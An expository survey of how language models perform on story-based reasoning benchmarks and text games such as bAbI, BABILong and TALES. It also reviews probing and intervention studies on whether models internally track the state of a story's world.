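The networks that first solved bAbI had trained on thousands of its questions. A language model can attempt the tasks without such training because the story, the question and a few worked examples fit into its prompt. In one version of the test, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the model reads a story of several dozen short sentences and must reply with a single word that exactly matches the answer key. The answer key originally gave path-finding answers as letters such as "n, w", so the test's designers changed them to "north west".

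On bAbI, a model gets no credit for answering "in the kitchen" instead of "kitchen", or for writing a count as a digit instead of a word, even if it followed the story. The worked examples in the prompt therefore have to show the expected answer format.

### bAbI without training

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* reports results for a late version of GPT-3 on all twenty tasks under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained a few questions with their answers. In the second, the examples also stated the information that leads to each answer. In the third, GPT-3 only translated the sentences into a formal notation, and a logic program did the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks.

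| Task | Examples | Examples with reasoning steps | GPT-3 translates, program reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one fact | 98.4 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 2, two facts | 60.8 | 72.2 | 100 |
| 3, three facts | 39.6 | 54.1 | 100 |
| 5, three-argument relations | 88.2 | 89.1 | 99.8 |
| 7, counting | 90.6 | 88.6 | 100 |
| 15, deduction | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 16, induction | 90.8 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 17, position | 66.0 | 70.8 | 100 |
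| 19, path finding | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |
| All twenty | 80.3 | 86.2 | 99.99 |

In the third condition, GPT-3 turned "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into the fact go(Max, bathroom). The program combined such facts using hand-written rules, including the rule that a state lasts until an event ends it. The program's near-perfect score means GPT-3 translated almost every sentence correctly, so most of its errors in the other two conditions came from combining the sentences. Path finding, which Weston and colleagues thought would need a general search procedure, remained the lowest-scoring task even with reasoning steps.

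The program disagreed with the answer key on only two questions, both about handovers and both ambiguous. Lee and colleagues also disagreed with the key on two handover questions, probably the same ones. Faulty reference answers therefore explain almost none of GPT-3's errors on most tasks. Induction is a possible exception, because about 6% of its items allow more than one answer. Researchers can write rules that pick the same answer as the key in these cases, but a model given a few examples has to guess.

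Even with reasoning steps, GPT-3 did worse on two-fact and three-fact questions than Kaushik and Lipton's story-only model, which had learned patterns in how the stories were generated during its training. A few examples can't teach a model those patterns, so GPT-3's lower scores better reflect how well it followed the stories.

Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, ran newer models on the first ten tasks. The median model got 99% on one-fact questions, 64% on two-fact questions and 38% on three-fact questions. These scores are very close to those of GPT-3 with plain examples. On counting, the median was 28%, compared with GPT-3's 90.6%. Newer models are unlikely to be so much worse at counting two or three objects, so the prompt or the expected form of the answer probably explains much of the difference.

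Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 85% on the two-fact task, and no model reached 80% on the three-fact task. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are far stronger, but researchers do not seem to have published plain bAbI scores for them.

bAbI's small set of names and relations also makes it easy to fit in training. StepGame, which its designers built partly for this reason, describes where objects are relative to one another, uses many more names and needs up to ten steps of reasoning. The self-attentive associative memory, which is nearly perfect on bAbI, got 53.4% on one-step StepGame stories with irrelevant sentences added and 11.8% on ten-step ones, about what a blind guess among nine relations would get. GPT-3 with reasoning steps fell from 61% at one step to 35% at five, on only 100 questions for each length.

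### Hiding the story in a book

BABILong makes bAbI longer without changing its logic. Kuratov and colleagues take a bAbI story and put sentences from English books between its lines, in the books' own order, until the text reaches the length they want. A reader meets something like this:

> … (pages of a novel) … Mary got the milk there. … (more pages) … Mary travelled to the hallway. … (more pages) … Where is the milk?

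The test's published sets include texts of up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than any novel. The test was a response to an older one, in which a model looks for a single planted sentence in a long text. Many models had become almost perfect at that.

Kuratov and colleagues tested 34 models and counted 85% correct as satisfactory. On one-fact questions, most models met this mark only with inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 and a large Llama 3.1 model met it up to 16,000 tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large Qwen 2.5 model up to 64,000. GPT-4 accepts 128,000 tokens, so it met the mark up to about an eighth of its limit. On two-fact questions, every model fell below 85% as soon as book text surrounded the facts.

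Searching the text first did not solve the problem. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks the passages most similar to the question and gives the model only those. With this method, accuracy on one-fact questions was about 60% whatever the length of the text, partly because the search ignores the order of the sentences, which matters. On two-fact and three-fact questions, accuracy was worse than guessing. In the example above, the search finds the sentence about the milk but misses the one about the hallway, which doesn't mention milk. The memory networks of 2015 handled such questions by adding the first fact to the question and searching again.

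Small networks trained on the tasks did far better than the large general models. One of them, based on GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, reads the text in segments of 512 tokens and carries a small memory from each segment to the next. After training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, it stayed accurate at 10 million tokens, and a later variant processed 50 million on the one-fact task, so the tasks are solvable at such lengths. But the network had 10,000 training samples per task, enough to learn the generator's patterns as well as the reasoning. It may also have learned simply to store sentences in bAbI's style and ignore everything else.

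### Length or reasoning?

A wrong answer on BABILong can mean that a model lost the facts among the pages or that it couldn't combine them. Testing the same questions without padding separates the two:

> lost to reasoning = 100 − accuracy without padding  
> lost to length = accuracy without padding − accuracy with padding

The median model scored 99% on the one-fact task without padding, so nearly all the losses with padding come from the added length. On the three-fact task, the median model lost 62 points even without padding.

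*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison using the harder three-fact questions, in which an object enters the same room twice. For instance, a football arrives in the garden from the bedroom and later from the bathroom, and the question is where it was before the garden. The answer is the bathroom, because the latest move counts. The last two columns of this table are differences between the paper's scores, in percentage points.

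| Model | No padding | 128,000 tokens | Lost to reasoning | Lost to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no training on the task | 20.3% | 18.7% | 79.7 | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, no training on the task | 31.2% | 14.1% | 68.8 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary training | 95.4% | 63.0% | 4.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Randomized YaRN | 89.5% | 83.9% | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, Randomized YaRN | 93.1% | 87.5% | 6.9 | 5.6 |

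Qwen2.5 lost only 1.6 points on longer texts (first row) because it already scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among the other five rooms. This small drop doesn't show that it handles long texts well. The effect of length is visible only once a model can do the task. After ordinary training on 4,000 examples of up to 8,000 tokens, the same model lost 32 points on longer texts.

Randomized YaRN reduces the loss of accuracy on long texts. Language models mark each token with its position in the text, and training only on short texts leaves out the high position numbers. Mehta and colleagues number the tokens of short training texts with ascending positions from a much wider range, which they widen further as training goes on. Accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 63.0% to 83.9%, even though the training texts were no longer than before. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come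 from unfamiliar positions rather than from having more sentences to search.

Mehta and colleagues also write that the three-fact task is not saturated "even among frontier LLMs". But they give no scores for leading models, and the models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. The claim is therefore poorly supported for the models of late 2026. Longer reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's score on CLUTRR and could help on this task too.

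### Padding that resembles the story

bAbI stories use short, plain, similar sentences that are rare in nineteenth-century novels. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a model can tell the two apart with the help of a few examples. Sileo's *Logic Haystacks* (2025) makes this the main objection to such tests, since a model that discards the irrelevant text has only a short problem left. A second objection is that the padding can interfere with the problem. If a character called Mary walked into the garden in one of the novels, a careful reader might give an answer that differs from BABILong's key.

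Sileo's alternative is to make the distractors from the same material as the problem. A program writes up to 2,048 simple statements, about 25,000 tokens in all, and the model must find the ones that together contradict a further claim. For example:

> Everyone who is happy is rich.  
> Mary is happy.  
> Nina is rich.  
> Claim: Mary is not rich.

The first two statements contradict the claim, and the third is a distractor. A theorem prover checks that the statements do not contradict one another. It also checks that removing any one piece of evidence eliminates the contradiction with the claim, so every problem has exactly one right answer.

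Sileo then kept the problems the same but replaced the distractors with sentences from essays by the programmer Paul Graham, the usual padding in such tests. All the models he tested, from the Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o families, could find a planted sentence in at least 32,000 tokens of unrelated text. With essays as padding, they did well on contradictions that involved one statement, but with look-alike distractors their scores had already collapsed at 128 statements. When the contradiction involved two statements, no model scored above 20% with 1,024 statements. Gemini 1.5 Flash was clearly the best model only when the distractors resembled the evidence.

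These results don't measure the effect of length alone, because each look-alike distractor adds reasoning as well as text. A model can easily dismiss a sentence from an essay, but it has to check a statement about Mary against the claim. The models also date from 2024 and were told to answer directly.

This objection partly applies to BABILong. Its three-fact stories contain between 4 and 320 bAbI sentences, of which only three matter, so they have distractors of the right kind. But as the text gets longer, only the surrounding novel grows, and the number of distractors stays the same. A high score at a million tokens may therefore show only that a model can pick out a few dozen sentences that don't belong in the novel and then solve the ordinary bAbI task.

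### Text games without training

Language models can play text games in the same way, by reading the game's text and replying with commands. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, collected 122 games and have updated the results with models of late 2026. The first four of their five suites are synthetic, meaning that researchers made them to test or train agents:

- TextWorld, ten cooking games in which the player follows a recipe
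- TextWorldExpress, 16 games that run on a faster program, including sorting and arithmetic
- ALFWorld, 12 household chores such as heating an apple and putting it on the dining table
- ScienceWorld, 30 school science tasks such as melting lead
- Jericho, 54 adventure games written for people, including *Zork I*

The prompt tells the model that it is playing a text game, should aim for the highest score and can type "help". Unlike the agents in the 2021 experiment with coded text, the model gets no list of working commands. Each game lasts up to 100 commands. The table gives the average percentage of available points scored and the length of a walkthrough, which is a list of commands that plays the game from start to finish.

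| Suite | Walkthrough, commands | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 13.7 | 100 | 100 | 83.6 | 29.7 |
| TextWorldExpress | 33.1 | 100 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| ALFWorld | 5.8 | 100 | 100 | 56.7 | 0 |
| ScienceWorld | 41.7 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 61.4 | 15.7 |
| Jericho | 87.2 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Claude Fable 5 played each game once, and the other models played each game five times. Cui and colleagues ran the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only on Jericho, where they scored 24.9 and 20.0 in the first 100 commands. Following the walkthroughs earns only 58.2% of Jericho's points in the first 100 commands, so the realistic ceiling is well below 100.

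Small changes in the set-up can change these scores a lot. When Cui and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the list of working commands at each step, as some other benchmarks do, its TextWorld score rose from 18% to 39%. When Claude Opus 4.8 typed its commands as plain text, it often went on to invent the game's replies and treat them as real. On matched games, it averaged 38.9% when it submitted commands through a separate tool and 5.3% when it didn't, so the lower score clearly doesn't measure how well it can play.

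### Why the generated games are easier

The synthetic games are short and reuse a few kinds of goal. In ALFWorld, the player finds an object, perhaps washes, heats or cools it, and puts it somewhere. Language models have already learned from ordinary text that plates are in kitchens and that microwaves heat food, whereas the QAit agents started without such knowledge. ALFWorld gives the least help with mistakes, responding to every failed command with "Nothing happens", yet the leading models complete all 12 chores.

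Length alone doesn't explain the low Jericho scores. Walkthroughs finish seven of the 54 games within 50 commands, but even the best models in the 100-command tests did not complete those seven consistently. Each human-written game has its own vocabulary and puzzles, and sometimes its own logic, and a wrong move can make the game unwinnable without the player noticing. Games about chores and recipes give a player little practice with these difficulties.

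Cui and colleagues automatically checked for two kinds of mistake: repeating a command that had already failed, and trying to use something that wasn't there. They detected the second kind by replaying the game and checking each command against the world state. The object may never have existed, may be gone, or may be in a room the player has left. The top ten models made between 4.4 and 9.5 such mistakes per game, compared with a median of 32 for all 76 model configurations.

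Claude 3.5 Haiku made an extreme version of the first mistake. In *Zork I*, after the game displayed "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered", the model entered "pray" for 36 commands.

The stronger models mostly fail instead by running out of useful things to try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points in *Zork I* by its 71st command and spent the rest of the game revisiting rooms. Cui and colleagues could not detect this failure automatically, because sensible exploration also takes many commands that earn no points.

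Reasoning before each command helps somewhat. Cui and colleagues compared five strong model configurations that reason first with five that don't. The reasoning group averaged 16.2% on Jericho, and the other group averaged 10.0%. The reasoning group was still gaining points in the last 25 commands of 33.6% of its games, compared with 19.5% for the other group. But both groups fell into repeated patterns of commands in about half of their games.

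Some of the low scores also come from ending games early. Four of the Jericho games give no points until late, so a player who is close to winning at the hundredth command can still have a score of zero. In one of them, *The Weapon*, the leading models all scored zero with 100 commands, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 won every time with 500.

### Five hundred commands

Over all 54 games, the longer limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 24.9% to 66.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 57.0%. On 18 of the games, Astra got every point in all five attempts. The agents of 2021 scored around a fifth of the available points on a smaller set of games.

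The walkthroughs reach 95.8% in 500 commands. Astra was 29 to 33 points behind them at every limit from 100 to 500 commands, so more commands alone are unlikely to close the gap. In 29 games, Astra never got the maximum score in five attempts, although the walkthrough reaches it within the limit in 21 of them.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

A model can score well on a familiar game by remembering what other players did. While playing *Zork I*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about a "grue", a monster from the *Zork* games that had not come up in its own playthrough. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary on the first move of the same game includes "I know the classic walkthrough".

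However, knowing a walkthrough is not enough to win. OpenAI's o3 scored only 20.9% in *Zork I* with 1,000 commands, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored less. From reading the transcripts, Cui and colleagues concluded that the older models began a remembered sequence but got lost after a death or an unexpected event, whereas Astra recovers. Their automatic counts support this only modestly, since Astra made 7.1 detectable mistakes per Jericho game and the top ten models made between 7.7 and 11.6.

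The scores on individual games also show the limits of recall. All the games in this table are well known to text adventure players, and their walkthroughs are easy to find.

| Game | Walkthrough, 500 commands | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossal Cave Adventure* | 100 | 89.1 | 99.6 |
| *Zork I* | 100 | 85.7 | 100 |
| *Zork III* | 100 | 100 | 91.4 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 100 | 39.5 | 27.5 |
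| *Spellbreaker* | 100 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| *Sorcerer* | 100 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

If the models could recite walkthroughs, they should do well on all six games. Their uneven scores may mean that they remember some walkthroughs much better than others, or that a small mistake matters more in some games. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, or how much of the 100% in *Zork I* comes from memory.

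For a cleaner test, Cui and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra play *Break-In*, a less documented game outside their collection, with its built-in hints switched off. In one puzzle, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. At its 177th command, Astra reasoned that a red hat resembles a rooster's comb. Forty commands later it put the hat on, and the cockerel let it in. Reaching the idea this slowly looks like solving a puzzle, not following a list of commands. But this is one puzzle in one run, and Astra may have seen the solution even though the game is less documented.

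*Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much a system can achieve by replaying stored moves. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, played the same game many times while a separate memory recorded what had worked. In the last four attempts, the system could replay its best sequence of commands as long as the game's text matched the record. On five Jericho games, replay replaced 79% to 86% of the requests to the language model in those attempts. Without replay, the score in one *Zork* game fell from 20.8 to 12.0.

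In ScienceWorld, the objects, materials and locations change between attempts, so a stored sequence of actions may no longer fit. The memory still helped. On a task about electrical conductivity, the system averaged 87.3 over the last four of its ten attempts, compared with 47.5 for the best rival method. Much of this gain probably came from knowing which kinds of action had been useful, since a fixed route would often fail. Varying the world between attempts therefore separates this ability from memorizing a route better than repeating one game does.

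Generated stories look less prone to contamination than famous games, but Kuratov and colleagues' claim that bAbI and BABILong are "immune" to it is true only of newly generated items. The official bAbI questions have been public since 2015, and BABILong's evaluation set is public too. New items also come from the same templates, so a model could learn the generator's patterns from the old files and answer some new questions without using the story.

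The synthetic games in TALES have the same weakness because its standard version uses fixed, public games, though ALFWorld has a setting that substitutes other games. Cui and colleagues expect every human-written game to become contaminated once transcripts of it are online, and they suggest using games that did not exist before the test. One model would write a game, a person would check it, and another model would play it. The playing model could not have memorized the solutions, but it could guess them if the writing model reused familiar puzzles.

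## Do language models keep track of the story's world internally?

A score on a story task or a text game can't show whether the model followed the events, used a shortcut or remembered the answer. Harder tests can expose a shortcut, as Dyna-bAbI did when T5 gave conflicting answers about the same person. But each test exposes only the shortcuts its designers thought of, so researchers also look inside the model for a representation of the world state.

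A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network recalculates using other words in the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify one fact from the activations, such as which room Mary's apple is in, while the model stays fixed. If the probe is accurate on stories it has not seen, either the activations contain the fact in some form or the probe has learned to work it out from the words. To guard against the second possibility, researchers keep the probe very simple, often just a weighted sum, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network.

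A probe may also find information that the model never uses, which *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes as a key limitation of probes. Researchers can test for this with an intervention, in which they change some of the activations and see whether the model's answer changes to match. If they replace the activations that seem to mean "garden" with those that seem to mean "kitchen", and the model then answers "kitchen", it was relying on those activations.

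### Probing for beakers and keys

Henaff and colleagues had already read people's locations out of their entity network, but they had built it with a memory slot for each entity. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for a world state in T5 and BART, which had learned mostly from ordinary text and have no such slots.

The researchers used texts from two sources. Each Alchemy text lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers, then gives instructions written by people to pour, drain or mix them. The other texts were transcripts of TextWorld games, in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. The researchers first trained each model to continue these texts, then froze it and trained the probe. For Alchemy, the probe was trained to predict a beaker's final contents from the model's activations for the words that describe its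 initial contents. This can work because T5 and BART process the whole text before they finish representing any word, so their representations of the first words can reflect later events.

The table gives the percentage of beakers or game objects for which the T5 probe got every fact right, and the percentage of whole situations it got right.

| Method | Alchemy, each beaker | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, each object | TextWorld, whole situation |
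|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on T5 without the extra training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The probe did better on T5 than on the untrained network, and most of the advantage came from T5's original training on general text. In Alchemy, the probe could read a beaker's state only from the words about that beaker, and it did best on the colour word. In TextWorld, however, reading an object's state from the words for a different object lowered the score by only one to three points.

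For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same starting contents. One ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They took the activations for the first text and replaced the part describing the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. If the activations record the beakers' contents, the model should then treat both beakers as empty. The next instruction T5 generated was compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed activations.

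Li, Nye and Andreas concluded that the models contain simple, approximate "models of meaning". They also pointed out that the probe recovered the whole situation at most about half the time, in tasks that most people would find very easy.

### An objection, and a test with boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, checked which beakers the probe had got right. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test were the same as at the start. Another 24.9% had become empty, often through an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which leaves the beaker empty whatever it held before. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the starting contents with the instructions. The probe was right about 86.8% of the unchanged or emptied beakers and 3.1% of the remaining 12.4%.

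The other results have similar faults. In TextWorld, some facts hold in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom, and always giving the most common answer scores 88.5%. This could explain why it hardly mattered which object's words the probe read. In the intervention, the transplanted activations always came from a text in which someone drains the beaker, so the experiment may show only that those activations contain a trace of the word "drain".

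Kim and Schuster then built a test of their own, with seven boxes and everyday objects. A short item in its style might be:

> Box 1 holds the book, Box 2 the apple and Box 3 the bell.  
> Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2.  
> Remove the apple from Box 2.  
> Box 2 contains …

The test has to meet four conditions. Models must not be able to guess where things are from patterns in ordinary text, such as eggs usually ending up in bowls. No single word may give away a result, so there is no instruction to "empty" a box. The worked examples must share few words with the test items, and no test item may be an example with the names changed. To reduce the shared wording, another version used different objects and phrasing in the examples and the test items. Each full item has twelve changes, and models are asked about every box after each change. Boxes whose contents had changed were scored separately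 from those still as described at the start.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the smaller Flan-T5 models mostly repeated each box's starting contents, so they did well on unchanged boxes and failed on changed ones. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that picks objects mentioned together with the box. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases. All the GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on a lot of computer code, beat all the GPT-3 models, which hadn't. One of the GPT-3.5 models had received no training from human feedback, so Kim and Schuster attributed the advantage to code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported this with tests of open models. Training on code may help because it is hard to continue a program correctly without knowing what its variables currently hold.

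T5 could also learn the task from examples. It became almost perfect on items like those it had trained on. After training on sequences of at most two changes, it got more than 45% right on longer ones. Its accuracy fell much further when the test was worded differently from the training examples.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) objected in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that the boxes test is closer to running a program than to reading. They used a program to generate short, readable narratives about people carrying up to four objects between places, and gave the same texts to models and to 48 people. The people had 40 seconds to read and scored 79.3% when choosing between answers. Pythia, which was trained on text without special emphasis on code, reached human level at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about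 70 billion parameters each, were almost perfect.

This doesn't refute the result about code, because the question was easier. Drożdż and Heilbron asked where one object ended up. The small models only had to give the right place a higher probability than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. A model that links each object to the last place mentioned with it might do well, whereas listing a box's contents requires checking every object that ever entered it. The results held when they replaced the objects with invented words, so familiar associations, such as milk with fridges, don't explain the scores.

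### Combining changes in pairs

The box and beaker experiments don't show how a model gets from a list of changes to a final state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with a simpler problem. They trained language models, most with 160 million parameters, to report the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 reshuffles.

A person would probably update the order after each reshuffle. The researchers found no sign that any model did this. Their probes and interventions instead suggested that the models combine neighbouring reshuffles into larger ones. For eight reshuffles, a to h, a simplified version is:

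> first layer: ab, cd, ef, gh  
> second layer: abcd, efgh  
> third layer: abcdefgh

This works because two reshuffles in a row have the same effect as a single reshuffle that combines them. Each layer doubles the number of reshuffles combined, so seven layers are enough for 100. The model does this for every point in the sequence in parallel, so it can find the order after the eighth reshuffle without first working out the order after the seventh, as a step-by-step reader would have to.

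Some models also used a shortcut. Every reshuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of two-object swaps. Counting the odd reshuffles determines whether the overall result is even or odd, which rules out half the possible final orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. These models worked this out in their early layers, then identified the correct order among those left by combining the reshuffles in pairs.

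Which method a model learned depended on its type, its starting values and the order of its training examples. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned plain pairing if they had trained on general text first, and the version with the shortcut if they hadn't. The researchers could push a model towards the shortcut by first teaching it to predict only even or odd.

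Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly. Models with the shortcut generally failed sooner, though they could still tell even from odd at lengths where they no longer found the right order. The models were trained specifically on reshuffling, and Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether models use the same methods on stories.

Reshuffling is also harder than most of what happens in bAbI. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) uses the commands of a computer program to sort changes into four levels. The story events below are illustrations.

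| Kind of change | In a program | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 | Mary was born in Leeds. |
| A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 | Mary went to the garden. |
| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Mary picked five more apples. |
| Values change places | (x, y) = (y, x) | Mary and John swapped seats. |

Recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two fell as the sequences got longer and was nearly zero on the hardest problems. None of bAbI's ten commands swaps two things in one step, so a perfect bAbI score is no evidence about the fourth level.

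### A removal that applies everywhere

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the boxes task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using models that had not been trained on it, mainly CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters. Unlike T5 and BART, CodeLlama processes text only from left to right, so its representations of the words that describe a box at the start cannot reflect later changes.

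The researchers placed probes on the last word before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Another set predicted whether each object was in the box that the question was about, and these approached 90%, where chance was 50%. The model therefore seems to gather the relevant facts all at once when the question arrives, instead of applying the changes in order or looking up the box in a record of all of them. A simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, but the researchers also probed the ends of the instructions and found no running record there either.

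Gathering facts late is a reasonable method only if the model treats each change correctly, and it handles removals badly. When it processes an instruction such as "Remove the hat from Box 0", it attaches a kind of "removed" mark to the word "hat", which makes it less likely to name a hat in any box. When the researchers erased the mark from the activations of "hat", the model named the hat again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box number had no such effect.

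Kim and Schuster designed their test to block shortcuts, but each object in it exists only once, so a model can ignore which box an object came from and still be right. Tang, Zhao and colleagues predicted that this shortcut would fail on three kinds of item. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Item | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
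| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first item is slightly unfair because it tells the model to remove something that isn't there, and a person might also wonder what was meant. The second describes an ordinary situation. Erasing the mark corrected between 59% and 74% of the failures on these two items, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's failures on the third item, where a model also has to know which instruction came last.

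### When the record is in the text

Models that reason before answering can write down the world state. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied such written records in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about converting resources. The player starts with some items and tries to reach a goal by applying rules that exchange items for others. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to write out the whole search, noting whether each set of items they reached was new or had been seen before.

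The models used the search method they had learned from the examples. Some examples explored all the nearby options first, and others followed one path to its end. After training on both, a 4-billion-parameter model could solve 94.5% of the problems with either method. It never switched methods mid-search before making its first mistake.

Of the first mistakes, 92% came at steps where a model had to record whether a situation was new. In 68% of cases, it had applied the rule correctly but reversed the label. Such mistakes occurred in only about three of every thousand steps, but a long search has many steps. The researchers restarted 767 of the failed searches just before the mistake. Without help, 16.5% of the continuations were correct throughout, compared with 44.5% when the researchers supplied only the label, "new" or "seen before".

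The final plan was valid in about 87% of cases with or without the hint. A wrong entry in the record seldom ruined the answer, because most puzzles have more than one solution. The share of right answers overstates how well the models kept track, as it did for the QRAQ agents that answered correctly after asking the wrong questions. The study examined what the models wrote, not their activations, so it shows where a written record goes wrong but not why.

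### Can a model run the world itself?

A model that keeps track of a world should be able to take the simulator's place, receiving the current state and an action and producing the next state. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 this way on text games and found it unreliable. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that, on the same data, a model trained by reinforcement learning was right 73.6% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 33.1% when something changed. As with the beakers, averaging the two kinds of case hides how poorly the model predicts changes.

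Small errors matter more when each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model simulated the household game ALFWorld while an agent did chores in it. The agent succeeded in 97% of its tasks, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same commands in the real game. If a simulating model wrongly lets the player take a plate from a locked cupboard, for instance, its later predictions can be consistent with the player having the plate but not with the real game. With a second system, which reconstructed and enforced the game's rules, the agent succeeded in only 88% of its tasks, but 85% of the runs also worked in the real game.

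*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of work. In its first part, a model receives a story in instalments and has to make each event happen in a simulated world, using tools that change the world's record. For example, if a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard opens the gate, a model could move both characters there and open it without having the courier hand over the card. The benchmark therefore scores separately whether the events happened and whether they were correctly related to each other. On the nine stories that all models attempted, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for events and from 0.51 to 0.74 for relations. In the hardest version, which provides only a map and leaves the model to create the objects and rules, models met an average of 36% of the requirements about causes, compared with 68% in the easiest.

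A language model judges whether the events took place, and it can make mistakes. The second part avoids this problem because a program compares each forecast with what the simulator computes. The better models scored 0.56 to 0.72 out of 1 when they had the exact rules, and none exceeded 0.15 when they had only descriptions of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on the rule text and haven't mastered how the world works. But nobody could compute exact values from vague rules, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the models track the world.

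The effect of how far ahead the models had to predict is better evidence. Even with exact rules, their average score fell from 0.68 to 0.44 as they predicted further ahead without feedback. When the simulator reported the true state after each step, accuracy hardly fell, even with the vague rules. The models' errors grew mainly when they had to update the state themselves. The eight models included Qwen 3.8 Max, which did best at simulating the world, but no Claude or GPT-6 models.

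### Does a learned record count as reasoning?

Li, Nye and Andreas make the strongest case that language models keep track of a story's world. If a network that has only read text holds a description of a situation, and editing that description changes what it writes next, then it is doing in a small way what a reader does. Some support comes from research, cited by Drożdż and Heilbron, on networks trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. These networks formed an internal picture of the board, which guided their predictions even for positions that could not arise in a real game. But the same review also cites a network that predicted routes through a city almost perfectly while its internal map made no geographical sense, so good predictions don't guarantee an accurate internal picture.

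The removal mark fits the opposing view that a shortcut is not reasoning, even if it works on most items. CodeLlama's method gives the right answer in the original boxes test only because no object appears twice in that test. A reader who understood "Remove the pill from Box 0" would have no trouble with a second pill in Box 3.

But the view goes too far if it requires a model to update the state one event at a time, as a simulator does. The models that combined reshuffles in pairs didn't do this, yet their method is correct for any sequence of reshuffles short enough for the model to handle. bAbI was meant to test whether a system could learn the rules that connect events to outcomes, and a model that applies those rules in an unusual order has still learned them. An answer should count against a model if it depends on something the story's events don't determine, such as how many pills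 the generator happens to create.

By that standard, the evidence for ordinary language models is mixed and depends on their size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 almost never left out an object that someone had put back, but it still left out the second pill in 27% of cases. Tang, Zhao and colleagues found hints of a removal signal tied to the particular box, but it was too weak to override the general one. The larger model may have both the correct rule and the shortcut, and its answer may depend on which is stronger in a given story.
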